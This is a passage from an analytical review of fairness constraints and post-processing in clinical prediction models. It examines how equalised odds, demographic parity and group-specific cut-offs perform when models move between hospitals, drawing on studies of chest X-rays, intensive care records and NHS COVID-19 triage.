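The example assumes that the link between group and disease arises only from how patients were referred. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) asked more generally which constraint removes such a link from a model's predictions. Their ideal model would make the same prediction for a person if the person's group, and the features it affects, had been different but nothing else had changed. Nobody can observe the same person in a different group, so the researchers used causal graphs to derive the pattern that such a model's predictions must show in observed data.

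The parity condition that the scores must satisfy depends on the direction of cause and effect between features and outcome. When the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes signs on a scan, the scores must satisfy equalised odds. When the features cause the outcome and an unrecorded common cause links group and outcome, the scores must satisfy demographic parity. When the features cause the outcome but group and outcome are linked only because of who entered the dataset, the scores must satisfy equalised odds, provided that the features affected by group add nothing useful to the prediction.

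This supports equalised odds for diagnostic models, but for prognostic models it can support demographic parity, which is harder to accept. Suppose that group membership affects blood pressure through where people live and work, and that blood pressure causes heart attacks. The ideal model would have to ignore the part of blood pressure that group membership explains, even though that part raises the risk of a heart attack at every hospital.

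Veitch and colleagues proved that the invariant model that is most accurate at the training hospital is also the most accurate invariant model at the new one. The proof assumes that both hospitals have the same causal relationships and the same overall outcome rate, and differ only in the accidental link between group and outcome. If that link comes from an unrecorded common cause, the proof also assumes that this cause and the useful features have separate, additive effects on the outcome. The result applies only to invariant models, so a model that uses features affected by the group may be more accurate at both hospitals if those features carry real information.

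Their experiments used product reviews and other text, with a review's sentiment standing in for the patient's group. They trained language models on data with one link between sentiment and outcome, then varied the link in the test data. Unconstrained models lost accuracy rapidly as the link reversed, and in one task ended up worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty stayed the most accurate as the link changed, but were slightly less accurate under the original link. When the outcome caused the text, demographic parity was the wrong penalty, and it made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty.

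### Pneumonia, sex and chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour (2022) worked out the diagnostic case in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*. Let R(g, y) be the model's average error among patients in group g with outcome y. The average error at any hospital is then

Σ over y of P(Y = y) · [P(A = 0 | Y = y) · R(0, y) + P(A = 1 | Y = y) · R(1, y)].

If the whole distribution of scores satisfies equalised odds, R(0, y) and R(1, y) are equal, so the proportions of the two groups no longer affect the error. The error is then the same at every hospital with the same overall outcome rate, as in the 80% column of the table above. They also proved that the best model with this stable error satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity wherever the disease is more common in one group.

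A model's error can be stable without being low, as it is for a model that gives everyone the same score. The proof that the best stable model is fair also assumes that the disease looks much the same in both groups. Makar and D'Amour point out that this assumption fails for heart conditions that look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults. A model that could not use age would misread some of those electrocardiograms at every hospital.

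They tested the theory on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They kept 21,232 studies of patients who had either pneumonia or no abnormal finding, then removed enough healthy women from the training data that women made up 90% of the pneumonia patients and 10% of the healthy ones. As a result, 79% of women and 5% of men in the training data had pneumonia. They tested the models on six patient mixes, in which women's share of the pneumonia patients ranged from 10% to 95% while the overall prevalence stayed at 30%.

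The unconstrained network had the highest AUROC under the training mix, but its AUROC fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened and then reversed. The network with a demographic parity penalty learned the opposite dependence on sex, much as in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues. Two versions of the equalised odds constraint did better, one more so than the other.

The first version compared men and women directly, separately among patients with pneumonia and among healthy patients. This left some dependence on sex, probably because the comparisons used so few patients. A typical training batch of 64 images would contain about 19 pneumonia patients, two of them men.

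The second version weighted each patient by P(Y) · P(A) / P(Y, A), which makes pneumonia equally common in both sexes, and then penalised any remaining difference between the sexes. Each man with pneumonia counted about 17 times as much as each woman with it. This network had a lower AUROC than the unconstrained one under the training mix, but the best AUROC under the mixes furthest from the training mix. It also had a smaller equalised odds gap than the first version. Because large weights can make training unstable, Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the penalty on training and validation data. If the direct version's penalty is much larger on validation data, the weighted version is probably the better choice.

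The experiment is good evidence that networks can use sex as a shortcut and that the right penalty can reduce this. It is weaker evidence about hospitals, because all the images came from one dataset, the researchers created an extreme link between sex and diagnosis, and only that link changed between training and testing. They measured the fairness gap only under the training mix. The gap should be the same under the other mixes, because the X-rays within each combination of sex and diagnosis came from the same source, but a real hospital would also have different scanners and patients, which could change the gap.

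### When a constraint pays

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, calculated when a constraint improves overall performance in the new population. They began with risk parity, which requires the same average error in every group, and assumed that a given model's average error in each group stays the same in the new population.

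Suppose the unconstrained model has an error of R₁ in the majority group and a higher error, R₀, in the minority. The constrained model has an error of c in both. If the majority makes up a share q of the new hospital's patients, the constrained model has the lower average error when

q < (R₀ − c) / (R₀ − R₁).

If an unconstrained model has an error of 10% for the majority group and 30% for the minority group, and a constrained model has an error of 15% for both, the constraint lowers the average error only where the majority makes up less than 75% of patients. At a home hospital where the majority makes up 90% of patients, the constraint raises the average error from 12% to 15%. At a new hospital with equal groups, it lowers the average error from 20% to 15%.

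If the constraint achieves parity by raising the minority's error as well as the majority's, for example to 32% in both groups, the threshold is negative and the constrained model does worse at every hospital, whatever the mix of patients. A developer can test for this before using the model at a new hospital by checking whether the constraint lowered the error in any group at the original one.

Maity and colleagues also identified when a constrained model recovers the best possible model for the new population. That best model must satisfy the constraint, and the constraint must be able to correct for the way the population has changed. Equalised odds can correct for any change in the proportions of the groups among people with the outcome, and among people without it, as long as the overall outcome rate stays the same. The reversed prevalences in the scan example meet this condition.

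A parity constraint can reduce performance in a new population even if the best model for that population satisfies the constraint. Several models may satisfy it, and the one that performs best on the training hospital's data may do worse in the new population than the unconstrained model.

The researchers tested equalised odds on COMPAS, a reoffending dataset, with four groups defined by race and gender. On the original population, the constrained classifier was 66.0% accurate and the loosely constrained comparison 66.8%. When they resampled the test data to make the four groups equally large without changing the reoffending rate, the constrained classifier was more accurate, at 65.2% against 63.4%. The gain was larger than the loss, but the researchers had chosen a shift that met their condition.

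Hospitals rarely meet it so neatly, because most real shifts are compound.

### What constraints cost within groups

Clinical data provide little evidence that parity constraints usually help the worse-off group. Pfohl and colleagues used records of 198,644 inpatients at Stanford, 8.1 million people in an insurance database and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston to predict outcomes such as death, a long stay or readmission. They raised λ in ten steps from 0.001 to 10.

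Penalties for equalised odds and equal opportunity reduced performance within groups most consistently, and the losses grew as λ rose. Calibration within groups also generally worsened, although the unconstrained models had been fairly well calibrated. Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects, and sometimes changed performance very little. For readmission at Stanford, one such penalty raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69.

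The penalties also didn't always make the models fairer. When the researchers penalised differences between the sexes in the readmission scores of patients who were later readmitted, the gap on new patients was larger with the strongest penalty than with no penalty (0.0069 against 0.0056 on their measure).

All the test patients came from the same databases as the training patients, so the study doesn't measure performance at new hospitals. But like sensitivity, each group's AUROC stays the same if a new hospital differs only in its mix of groups or in how common the outcome is, so any loss in a group's AUROC caused by the constraint would carry over to that hospital.

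Any benefit at such a hospital must come from better calibration or from better ranking of patients in different groups against each other. In the scan example, the group-blind model ranks patients within each group the same way as the other model, so it loses only the shortcut. A constrained model that loses AUROC within groups has probably lost clinical information as well. This argument doesn't apply to hospitals where the features themselves have a different meaning, because a constraint might remove information that would be misleading there.

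Pfohl and colleagues caution that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off, compared with methods that impose the constraint directly.

Worst-group methods should be safer because they don't require making a better-served group worse off to achieve parity. Some of the same researchers later tested them in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), using records of 212,140 inpatients at Stanford and two intensive care databases. They compared ordinary training on all patients with GroupDRO, balanced sampling, a separate model for each group, and choosing the model that did best in its worst group.

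These methods rarely beat ordinary training, overall or in any group. The exceptions were mostly small gains in calibration, such as for Black patients under balanced sampling. When the groups were age bands, GroupDRO reduced AUROC and worsened calibration, particularly for younger patients.

These results look very different from those of Sagawa and colleagues, partly because the studies defined groups differently. Sagawa and colleagues combined the attribute with the label, so blond men were a separate group and the network could not do well by relying on gender. The hospital study grouped patients by age, sex or ethnicity alone. A model can use such an attribute as a shortcut and still have a low average error in every group, because the shortcut is correct on average within each group at the hospital where the model was trained.

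The worst-off group is also harder to identify in clinical data. In the Stanford data, prediction error was generally highest in the groups where the outcome was most common, and it had little relation to poor AUROC or calibration. A method that focuses on the highest error may therefore favor the group with the most frequent outcomes over the one where the model performs worst. The researchers tried to correct for this, but the gains were inconsistent.

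They concluded that collecting more data or better measurements from the affected groups may help more than changing the training method. They tested large models on large datasets, so worst-group training might still help when samples are smaller or imbalance is extreme.

### Single-hospital results from 2026

Newer studies show how much the measure used affects whether a constraint seems to help. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, predicted death in intensive care using records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, with 17,883 stays for training and 4,400 for testing. They compared an unconstrained network with several alternatives, including one that reweighted the training patients.

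Reweighting kept accuracy and AUROC high and brought the false positive rate close to zero in every group, but its median sensitivity across ethnic groups was only about 0.15 to 0.45, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the other models. A developer who looked only at AUROC and the false positive rate would have chosen a model that missed more than half the deaths.

In their own method, they trained the network on all patients, then retrained only the last layers on a sample with equal numbers from each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance, without balancing deaths. This lowered the median false positive rate from about 0.31 to 0.23 for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and from 0.23 to 0.18 for those on Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Sensitivity remained around 0.8 or higher.

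Performance varied widely within ethnic groups. Sensitivity after retraining was 0.81 for Black patients overall, but 0.94 for Black women on Medicare and 0.40 for Black women with other insurance, though the last figure is based on only five deaths. False positive rates ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 across four subgroups of the "Other" ethnic category, each with at least 24 deaths.

Resampling has also had mixed results with images. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of models that write chest X-ray reports, reweighting and oversampling narrowed some gaps between groups but left others large or noticeably lowered the reports' overall quality. The study's own training method narrowed the gaps with little loss of quality.

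The loss of sensitivity in the Boston study may be due more to the cut-off than to the model. All the models used a cut-off of 50%, although only 11% of the test patients died. With a sensitivity of about 0.8 and a false positive rate of about 0.25, fewer than a third of the patients flagged by the unconstrained network would have died, so its scores were probably too high. Reweighting seems to have lowered the scores without much harming the ranking of patients. If so, a lower cut-off would recover much of the lost sensitivity without retraining.

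## Equalising error rates by adjusting outputs after training

Post-processing makes a fitted model fairer by adjusting its scores or cut-offs for each group, which changes its error rates without retraining. The developer adjusts them until the groups have the same sensitivity, or the same share of patients flagged, on data from the hospital where the model was developed. This takes little effort, and it may be the only option for a hospital that has bought a model it can't retrain.

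### One cut-off per group

Suppose that patients with a disease score 2.0 on average in group 1 and 1.5 in group 2, while patients without it score 0 on average in both. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 1.0 then catches 84% of the cases in group 1 but only 69% in group 2. Lowering group 2's cut-off to 0.5 raises its sensitivity to 84%, which satisfies equal opportunity, but also raises its false positive rate from 16% to 31%.

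Hardt and colleagues showed that equal opportunity needs only one fixed cut-off per group, but equalised odds often needs more. In the example, the model separates sick from healthy patients better in group 1, so no pair of useful fixed cut-offs gives both groups the same sensitivity and false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues solve this by deciding at random whether to flag some patients. Group 1 would match group 2's sensitivity of 84% and false positive rate of 31% if the hospital flagged everyone in group 1 who scored above 1.17, plus a random 21% of those who scored lower.

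Group 1's false positive rate would then be almost double its rate at the ordinary cut-off of 1.0, its sensitivity would be the same, and nobody in group 2 would benefit. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a developer can get better results only by improving the model for the group on which it performs worst.

Random decisions are awkward in a clinic because the same patient could get different results. *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery* used software that chose two cut-offs per group and mixed them at random. To avoid this randomness, the developers replaced each pair with its weighted average. A single cut-off generally can't reproduce the error rates of a random mixture, so the groups' error rates may no longer match exactly, even where the model was developed.

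They also divided each patient's risk by the cut-off for that patient's group and converted the ratio x to x/(x + 1). A patient exactly at the cut-off therefore scores 0.5 in every group, whatever their actual risk, and the adjusted score is no longer a probability.

### Carrying the cut-offs to a new hospital

The cut-offs of 1.0 and 0.5 are right only if cases in group 2 score half a point lower than cases in group 1. The table shows group 2's sensitivity at new hospitals where that difference has changed. Group 1's sensitivity is 84% at all of these hospitals.

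| Average score of group 2's cases | Group 2's sensitivity, adjusted cut-off (0.5) | Group 2's sensitivity, common cut-off (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (difference doubled) | 69% | 50% |
| 1.5 (unchanged) | 84% | 69% |
| 1.75 (difference halved) | 89% | 77% |
| 2.0 (no difference) | 93% | 84% |

If group 2's cases average 2.0 at the new hospital, a single cut-off of 1.0 would give a sensitivity of 84% in both groups, but the adjusted cut-offs give 84% and 93%, creating a gap of nine percentage points. The adjusted cut-offs are fairer than the single one if the difference between the groups persists or grows, and the two approaches are about equally fair if it halves.

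The two groups' sensitivities stay equal if only the prevalence of the disease changes, for the reason given earlier. They also stay equal if a new scanner adds half a point to every score, although both sensitivities rise to 93% and false alarms become more common.

Data on scores, groups and outcomes from the training hospital aren't enough to determine which change to expect at a new one. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations in which such data are identical. In one, the outcome causes a feature, and the most accurate score combines that feature with the person's group. In the other, a feature such as wealth causes the outcome, which is loan repayment, and one group is wealthier. In both, subtracting a group-specific constant from the score makes it satisfy equalised odds.

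The correction can have different effects in the two situations at a new site where group and outcome are unrelated. In the first, the corrected score depends only on the feature that the outcome causes, so equalised odds still holds. In the second, if group and outcome are unrelated because both groups are equally wealthy there, the original score would be fair and the correction creates a gap between the groups.

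Separate cut-offs can also be unreliable for small groups. In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, researchers chose separate cut-offs for demographic subgroups and tested them on held-out patients. Performance hardly changed in large subgroups but fell in small ones, such as patients under 30, probably because the cut-offs fitted noise in the validation data. For example, if a developer sets a cut-off to catch 84% of 50 cases, sensitivity among new patients from the same hospital could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

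### Skin conditions in four countries

Schrouff and colleagues examined why a model's fairness changes between sites and whether post-processing helps. To locate a shift, they applied the reweighting test described earlier to each variable in a causal graph. The weights come from a classifier that predicts the site from the traits that need to match, such as age and sex.

Photographs contain too many pixels to compare one by one, so the researchers compare the outputs of a model that predicts the diagnosis from each photograph. The test can't detect differences that don't affect this model's outputs.

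They applied the test to the dermatology model described earlier, which was much less fair across age groups in Colombia than in the United States. According to the test, the site affected every variable in the graph. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the United States. After matching on age and sex, 3 of the 27 diagnostic categories still differed in frequency between the two countries. The photographs also differed between the countries for patients with the same diagnosis, age and sex.

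The researchers also tested the model on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows how often the correct condition was among the model's top three suggestions.

| Age group | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30 to 44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45 to 64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
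| 65 to 89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest gap, in points | 1.05 | 12.86 | 21.3 |

Only the age gap grew this much. In Colombia, the gap between men and women stayed at about one point, and the largest gap between skin types was 5.5 points, compared with 6 in the American test set. The skin type comparison is weak because that test set had only 53 patients with the two darkest skin types.

Adding the Australian cases roughly doubled the size of the training data but barely changed the age gap in Colombia. That gap, measured by whether the model's first suggestion was correct, was 11.4 points with the extra data and 11.5 without it.

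### From general to cardiac intensive care

The researchers tried post-processing on a different model, a neural network that used records from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The home data came from 17,641 patients in the medical, surgical and trauma units, and the new data from 10,442 patients in the coronary care and cardiac surgery units.

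They adjusted its outputs by age group with a method from Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*. It changes the original decisions as little as possible while keeping the fairness gap below a chosen limit. Each group k gets its own cut-off c, and the probability of a flag rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a band of width γ above it:

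probability of a flag = (f − c) / γ, limited to between 0 and 1,

where f is the model's score rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic proved that the best fair rule sometimes needs this randomness. In one of their examples, 40% of one group should certainly be flagged. The only plausible candidates in the other group all have a risk of 50% and make up 57% of it, so equal flag rates require flagging a random 70% of them.

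To measure the equalised odds gap, Schrouff and colleagues took the difference between the highest and lowest average predictions among age groups, separately for long and short stays, and averaged the two differences. They ran the adjustment once for demographic parity and once for equalised odds. The accuracy gaps in the table come from the equalised odds version.

| Gap between age groups | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
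|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Close to 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Demographic parity | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy, in points | 7.4 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 11.4 |

Post-processing almost eliminated the gaps in the general units. In the cardiac units, it tripled the equalised odds gap and raised the accuracy gap by more than four points. The change in demographic parity there was within the variation between runs. On these measures, a hospital would have done better using the original model in its cardiac units.

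Differences in accuracy by age suggest why. Before the adjustment, accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was 78.8% in the general units, close to the 76.6% for older patients. In the cardiac units it was 83.2%, close to the 84.2% for the most accurately predicted group. Corrections that suited the general units would therefore have been wrong for the cardiac units, much as in the worked example.

The researchers found that the type of unit affected patients' age and sex, five of 30 earlier illnesses, and treatments. They found no direct effect on laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay, but these checks were weak because there were few comparable patients: a classifier could identify the unit type 87% of the time from age, sex, illnesses and treatments. The model's data did not include the reason for admission, which probably influences all these variables.

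The researchers probably measured the near-zero gaps in the general units on the same patients that they used to set the adjustment. The test set there had about 1,760 patients, or roughly 220 for each combination of age group and outcome. With so few, chance alone would normally produce gaps of several points between groups. If they did reuse the patients, part of the apparent loss in the cardiac units would also have appeared among new patients in the general units. This reuse wouldn't explain why the adjusted model was less fair than the original in the cardiac units.

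The experiment also doesn't show what happens between hospitals, because all the units belong to one medical centre and use the same record system. Differences between hospitals in coding and equipment could make the result worse, but two general units in different hospitals might have more similar patients than a general and a cardiac unit. The researchers tested adjustment by only one attribute, with one method and for one outcome. The ten runs behind each figure used the same patients, so the variation between runs doesn't reflect the uncertainty from having sampled those particular patients.

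### Attempts in other populations

Other clinical studies of post-processing have mostly tested it in the same population they fitted it to. In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) studied four populations of 911 to 461,033 people in the United States, France and the United Kingdom. Several methods, including a new one that adjusts cut-offs by group, reduced differences in sensitivity. The researchers trained and tested within each dataset by cross-validation, so they did not apply cut-offs from one population to another. The datasets also differed in their features and in whether they defined depression by questionnaire, medical assessment or recorded diagnosis.

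In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of imposing fairness, including Hardt and colleagues' cut-offs, on non-clinical tasks such as predicting income. They used American census surveys covering all 50 states and found that the size of the effect varied greatly by state. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each improve or worsen. Fairness was more stable over time than accuracy, with and without an intervention.

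### Resetting the cut-offs for the new hospital

A new hospital can set its own cut-offs instead of using the original ones. How much data this takes depends on the fairness criterion. To flag the same share of patients in each group, the hospital needs only its own patients' scores and groups, so it can start before it has recorded any outcomes.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, developed such a method for hospitals where the outcome has become more or less common in some groups. It estimates the new prevalence in each group from unlabelled data, corrects the scores for it, and then searches for cut-offs that give every group the same flag rate. The prevalence π can be worked out because

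flag rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate,

and the two error rates carry over from home under this kind of shift. If a model with a sensitivity of 84% and a false positive rate of 16% flags 30% of a group, the prevalence is (30 − 16) / (84 − 16), or about 21%.

In a simulation where two groups swapped prevalences of 30% and 50%, the new method reduced the gap in flag rates from 0.106 with the home cut-offs to 0.020, but accuracy fell by about two points. Resetting the cut-offs on the new data without correcting the scores reduced the gap to 0.023, so most of the benefit came from using local patients rather than from correcting for the shift. Equalising flag rates also widened the equalised odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. The other tests used resampled public datasets and did not transfer models between hospitals.

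The method doesn't adjust for equalised odds, because a pure prevalence shift leaves the error rates within each group unchanged. The assumption that only prevalence has shifted can fail without any obvious sign. In the worked example, suppose that the disease affects 20% of group 2 at the new hospital, and that the group's cases now score 2.0 on average. With the cut-off of 0.5, the hospital flags 43% of the group. The formula with the home error rates then gives a prevalence of 23%, which looks plausible and doesn't reveal the nine-point gap in sensitivity.

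*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) proposed a training method whose fairness guarantees hold for any mix of groups at the new site, provided that patients within each group resemble those in the training data. For equal opportunity, this must hold for patients with the same group and outcome. If the higher equalised odds gap in the cardiac units reflects a real change in patients, both assumptions failed there and the guarantees would not apply.

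*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that per-group cut-offs kept their coverage to within 0.024 as a misleading correlation weakened or strengthened. Coverage is the share of cases in which a set of predicted labels includes the right one. The experiments did not test changes within groups.

Under any other shift, equalising sensitivity requires outcome data from the new hospital. The researchers who moved the opioid model to the Veterans Health Administration recommend tuning cut-offs for each subgroup, because the original cut-offs can become unsuitable when the outcome becomes more or less common. To estimate a sensitivity of 84% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 1.96² × 0.84 × 0.16 / 0.05², or 206, patients with the outcome in each group. If a group makes up 5% of all patients and 10% of that group has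 the outcome, the hospital would have to record outcomes for about 41,000 patients.

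## Experiments with health records from several hospitals

Schrouff and colleagues found that adjusting cut-offs after training tripled the gap between age groups when they moved a model from general to cardiac intensive care. A constraint applied during training might work better in a new setting, because it changes what the model learns from patients' features. Few researchers have tested this on records from a hospital that supplied no training data. The most direct test comes from the UK's National Health Service (NHS), which runs its hospitals through regional organisations called trusts.

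### An ethnicity adversary from Oxford at three other trusts

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, trained a neural network to detect COVID-19 in patients arriving at an emergency department from their vital signs and routine blood tests. The training patients all came from Oxford: 701 people with confirmed infections from the first wave, each matched with 20 people of similar age who had attended before the pandemic and so could not have had the disease.

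The researchers trained one ordinary network and one with an adversary that predicts ethnic group, set up for equalised odds as described earlier. To steer the predictor early in training, they added L_P / L_A, the predictor's error divided by the adversary's, to the usual formula, L_P − α · L_A. The added term shrinks as the predictor improves.

They tested both networks on 72,223 admitted patients, with a cut-off chosen to catch about 90% of infections. About a third were Oxford patients from the second wave, and the rest came from three trusts that were new to the model. To measure fairness, they calculated the standard deviation of sensitivity across ethnic groups, then did the same for the false positive rate. A standard deviation of 0.039 means the groups' rates typically differ from their average by about four percentage points. Each cell in the table below gives the ordinary network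 first and the adversarial one second.

| | Oxford, later patients | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,857 | 37,896 | 10,293 | 1,177 |
| Patients with COVID-19 | 2,012 | 2,005 | 439 | 144 |
| AUROC | 0.866, 0.867 | 0.867, 0.857 | 0.867, 0.864 | 0.894, 0.894 |
| Spread of sensitivity | 0.039, 0.022 | 0.049, 0.048 | 0.099, 0.098 | 0.096, 0.095 |
| Spread of false positive rate | 0.057, 0.054 | 0.036, 0.036 | 0.051, 0.039 | 0.104, 0.097 |

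The adversary had little effect on AUROC at any trust. It reduced the spread of sensitivity by 42% at Oxford, but by only 1% to 2% at the other trusts. The spread of false positive rates fell by about a quarter at Birmingham, more than at Oxford, and did not change at Portsmouth.

Yang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training "demonstrably improved" equalised odds with little or no loss of performance, and that external validation showed the method generalises. The adversarial network did have the smaller spread in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. But the reductions in the spread of sensitivity were too small to support their conclusion, and a hospital in Portsmouth that adopted the network to catch infections more evenly across ethnic groups would have gained almost nothing.

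Even the improvement at Oxford is uncertain because some ethnic groups were so small. Each group counts equally in the spread, regardless of its size. If COVID-19 was equally common in all groups, the Oxford test set included four or five infected Chinese patients, and the Birmingham test set included about two. Detecting one more infected patient in such a group can change the spread by more than 0.016, the entire improvement at Oxford. The researchers gave no confidence intervals for the spreads. They reported that the adversary significantly changed the scores (p < 0.0001), but that doesn't show that the scores became fairer.

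In theory, this should have been a favourable case. COVID-19 causes the changes in blood tests and vital signs, so a difference in prevalence alone would not change each group's sensitivity. But the trusts may also use different blood analysers and admit different kinds of patients, and the first-wave patients used for training may have differed from later ones.

The cut-off transferred less well to new hospitals than the AUROC did. At the Oxford cut-off, the networks wrongly flagged about 18% of uninfected patients at Bedfordshire and 33% to 37% at Portsmouth. This difference of at least 15 points was far larger than any change the adversary made to the gap between ethnic groups. The researchers suggest that each site should set its own cut-off.

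### Rewarding correct answers in small groups

The same team also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023, *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*). The program guesses each patient's diagnosis. The reward for a correct guess is larger if the patient's ethnic group is rare in the training data, and the penalty for a wrong guess is larger if the diagnosis is rare. The reward doesn't measure the gap between groups, so the method is closer to giving small groups extra weight than to a parity constraint.

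The researchers again trained on 18,687 Oxford patients (including those used for tuning) and tested on 38,964 patients at the other three trusts. This time they left out patients whose ethnicity was unknown, mixed or "other". The table compares two neural networks with two versions of the reinforcement learning model.

| | Ordinary network | Adversarial network | Reinforcement learning, no extra reward for rare groups | Reinforcement learning, extra reward |
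|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth: AUROC | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.838 | 0.834 |
| Portsmouth: spread of sensitivity | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Portsmouth: spread of false positive rate | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Birmingham: AUROC | 0.868 | 0.865 | 0.834 | 0.849 |
| Birmingham: spread of sensitivity | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.155 | 0.057 |
| Birmingham: spread of false positive rate | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
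| Bedfordshire: AUROC | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.898 | 0.923 |
| Bedfordshire: spread of sensitivity | 0.059 | Under 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| Bedfordshire: spread of false positive rate | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.010 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the extra reward. It narrowed the spread of sensitivity by 63% at Birmingham and 45% at Bedfordshire, and raised AUROC by 0.015 and 0.025 respectively, although these AUROC gains are within the margin of error. It changed almost nothing at Portsmouth. This is one of the few results in which a fairness method seems to improve both accuracy and fairness at hospitals new to the model.

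The reinforcement learning model is a weak starting point, however. The version with the extra reward had a lower AUROC than the ordinary network at Portsmouth and Birmingham, and its false positive rate was 9 to 12 percentage points higher at all three trusts. At Portsmouth, it wrongly flagged 49% of uninfected patients, compared with 37% for the ordinary network. A hospital would have to decide whether somewhat more even sensitivity is worth isolating so many uninfected patients.

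The adversarial results also differ from those in the team's other study of the same trusts, where the adversary hardly changed the spread of sensitivity outside Oxford. In this study, it narrowed the spread by a quarter at Portsmouth, widened it slightly at Birmingham and almost eliminated it at Bedfordshire. Chance must explain much of the Bedfordshire result, because the trust's data included only 71 South Asian and 36 Black patients, and only some of them were infected. With so few cases, a group's sensitivity can take only a handful of values. The disagreement between the studies suggests that the results depend heavily on which training patients and ethnic categories the researchers choose.

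The team also used the method to predict the discharge status of intensive care patients in the eICU database, which covers more than 200 American hospitals. On a single test set, the spread of sensitivity across ethnic groups was 0.032, compared with 0.033 for an ordinary network. The spread of false positive rates fell from 0.037 to 0.022, and AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.829.

### The hospital as the protected group

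A developer can use the same tools with the hospital in place of the ethnic group. The adversary is then trained to predict which hospital a patient attended. If the model is successfully trained against it, an infected patient is equally likely to be flagged at every hospital in the training data. Yang and colleagues mainly wanted fairness between hospitals, because a model trained mostly on one hospital's patients may perform badly for patients at the others.

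The method could also help at a new hospital, since scores may behave the same way at a fifth hospital if they do at four others. This resembles Wald and colleagues' idea of requiring calibration at every training hospital, but with error rates instead of calibration. One could test whether the method helps by training a model on all hospitals but one and evaluating it on the one left out.

None of the team's three studies of this approach tested the model at a hospital that had supplied no training data. In both 2023 studies, the researchers pooled patients from all four trusts before splitting them into training and test sets, so every trust in the test set had also supplied training data. *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) added the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, but it too contributed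 training patients. The table shows spreads across hospitals instead of ethnic groups, with the ordinary network first in each cell and the debiased model second.

| Study and method | Hospital sites | AUROC | Spread of sensitivity | Spread of false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 adversarial study, adversary | 4 | 0.905, 0.902 | 0.020, 0.017 | 0.053, 0.048 |
| 2023 reinforcement learning study, adversary | 4 | 0.891, 0.882 | 0.022, 0.022 | 0.065, 0.045 |
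| 2023 reinforcement learning study, reinforcement learning | 4 | 0.891, 0.879 | 0.022, 0.010 | 0.065, 0.040 |
| 2024 study, adversary | 5 | 0.866, 0.852 | 0.075, 0.074 | 0.246, 0.227 |
| 2024 study, reinforcement learning | 5 | 0.866, 0.858 | 0.075, 0.056 | 0.246, 0.204 |

Reinforcement learning narrowed the spreads more than the adversary did, and every method lowered AUROC slightly. These results are for the home hospitals, whose data trained the models, and they show that a developer can make a model's errors somewhat more even across those hospitals.

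Both models performed poorly at the Vietnamese hospital, which specialises in infectious diseases. All its patients in the dataset were in intensive care, and 75% had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% at the British trusts. The hospital supplied 2.6% of the training patients. The ordinary network wrongly flagged 83% of the uninfected patients there, and the reinforcement learning model wrongly flagged 76%, a difference of roughly six people among the 92 or so uninfected patients in the test set.

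False positive rates at the British and Vietnamese sites moved closer partly because false alarms became more common in Britain. Across all sites combined, where British patients make up 99% of the test set, the reinforcement learning model's false positive rate was 28%, compared with 24% for the ordinary network.

Among the Vietnamese patients, the choice of model affected AUROC more than the debiasing did. The ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.723, the adversarial network 0.757 and the reinforcement learning model 0.781. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached 0.836 without any fairness adjustment. It still flagged 84% of uninfected patients, so its better ranking of patients would have helped only with a different cut-off.

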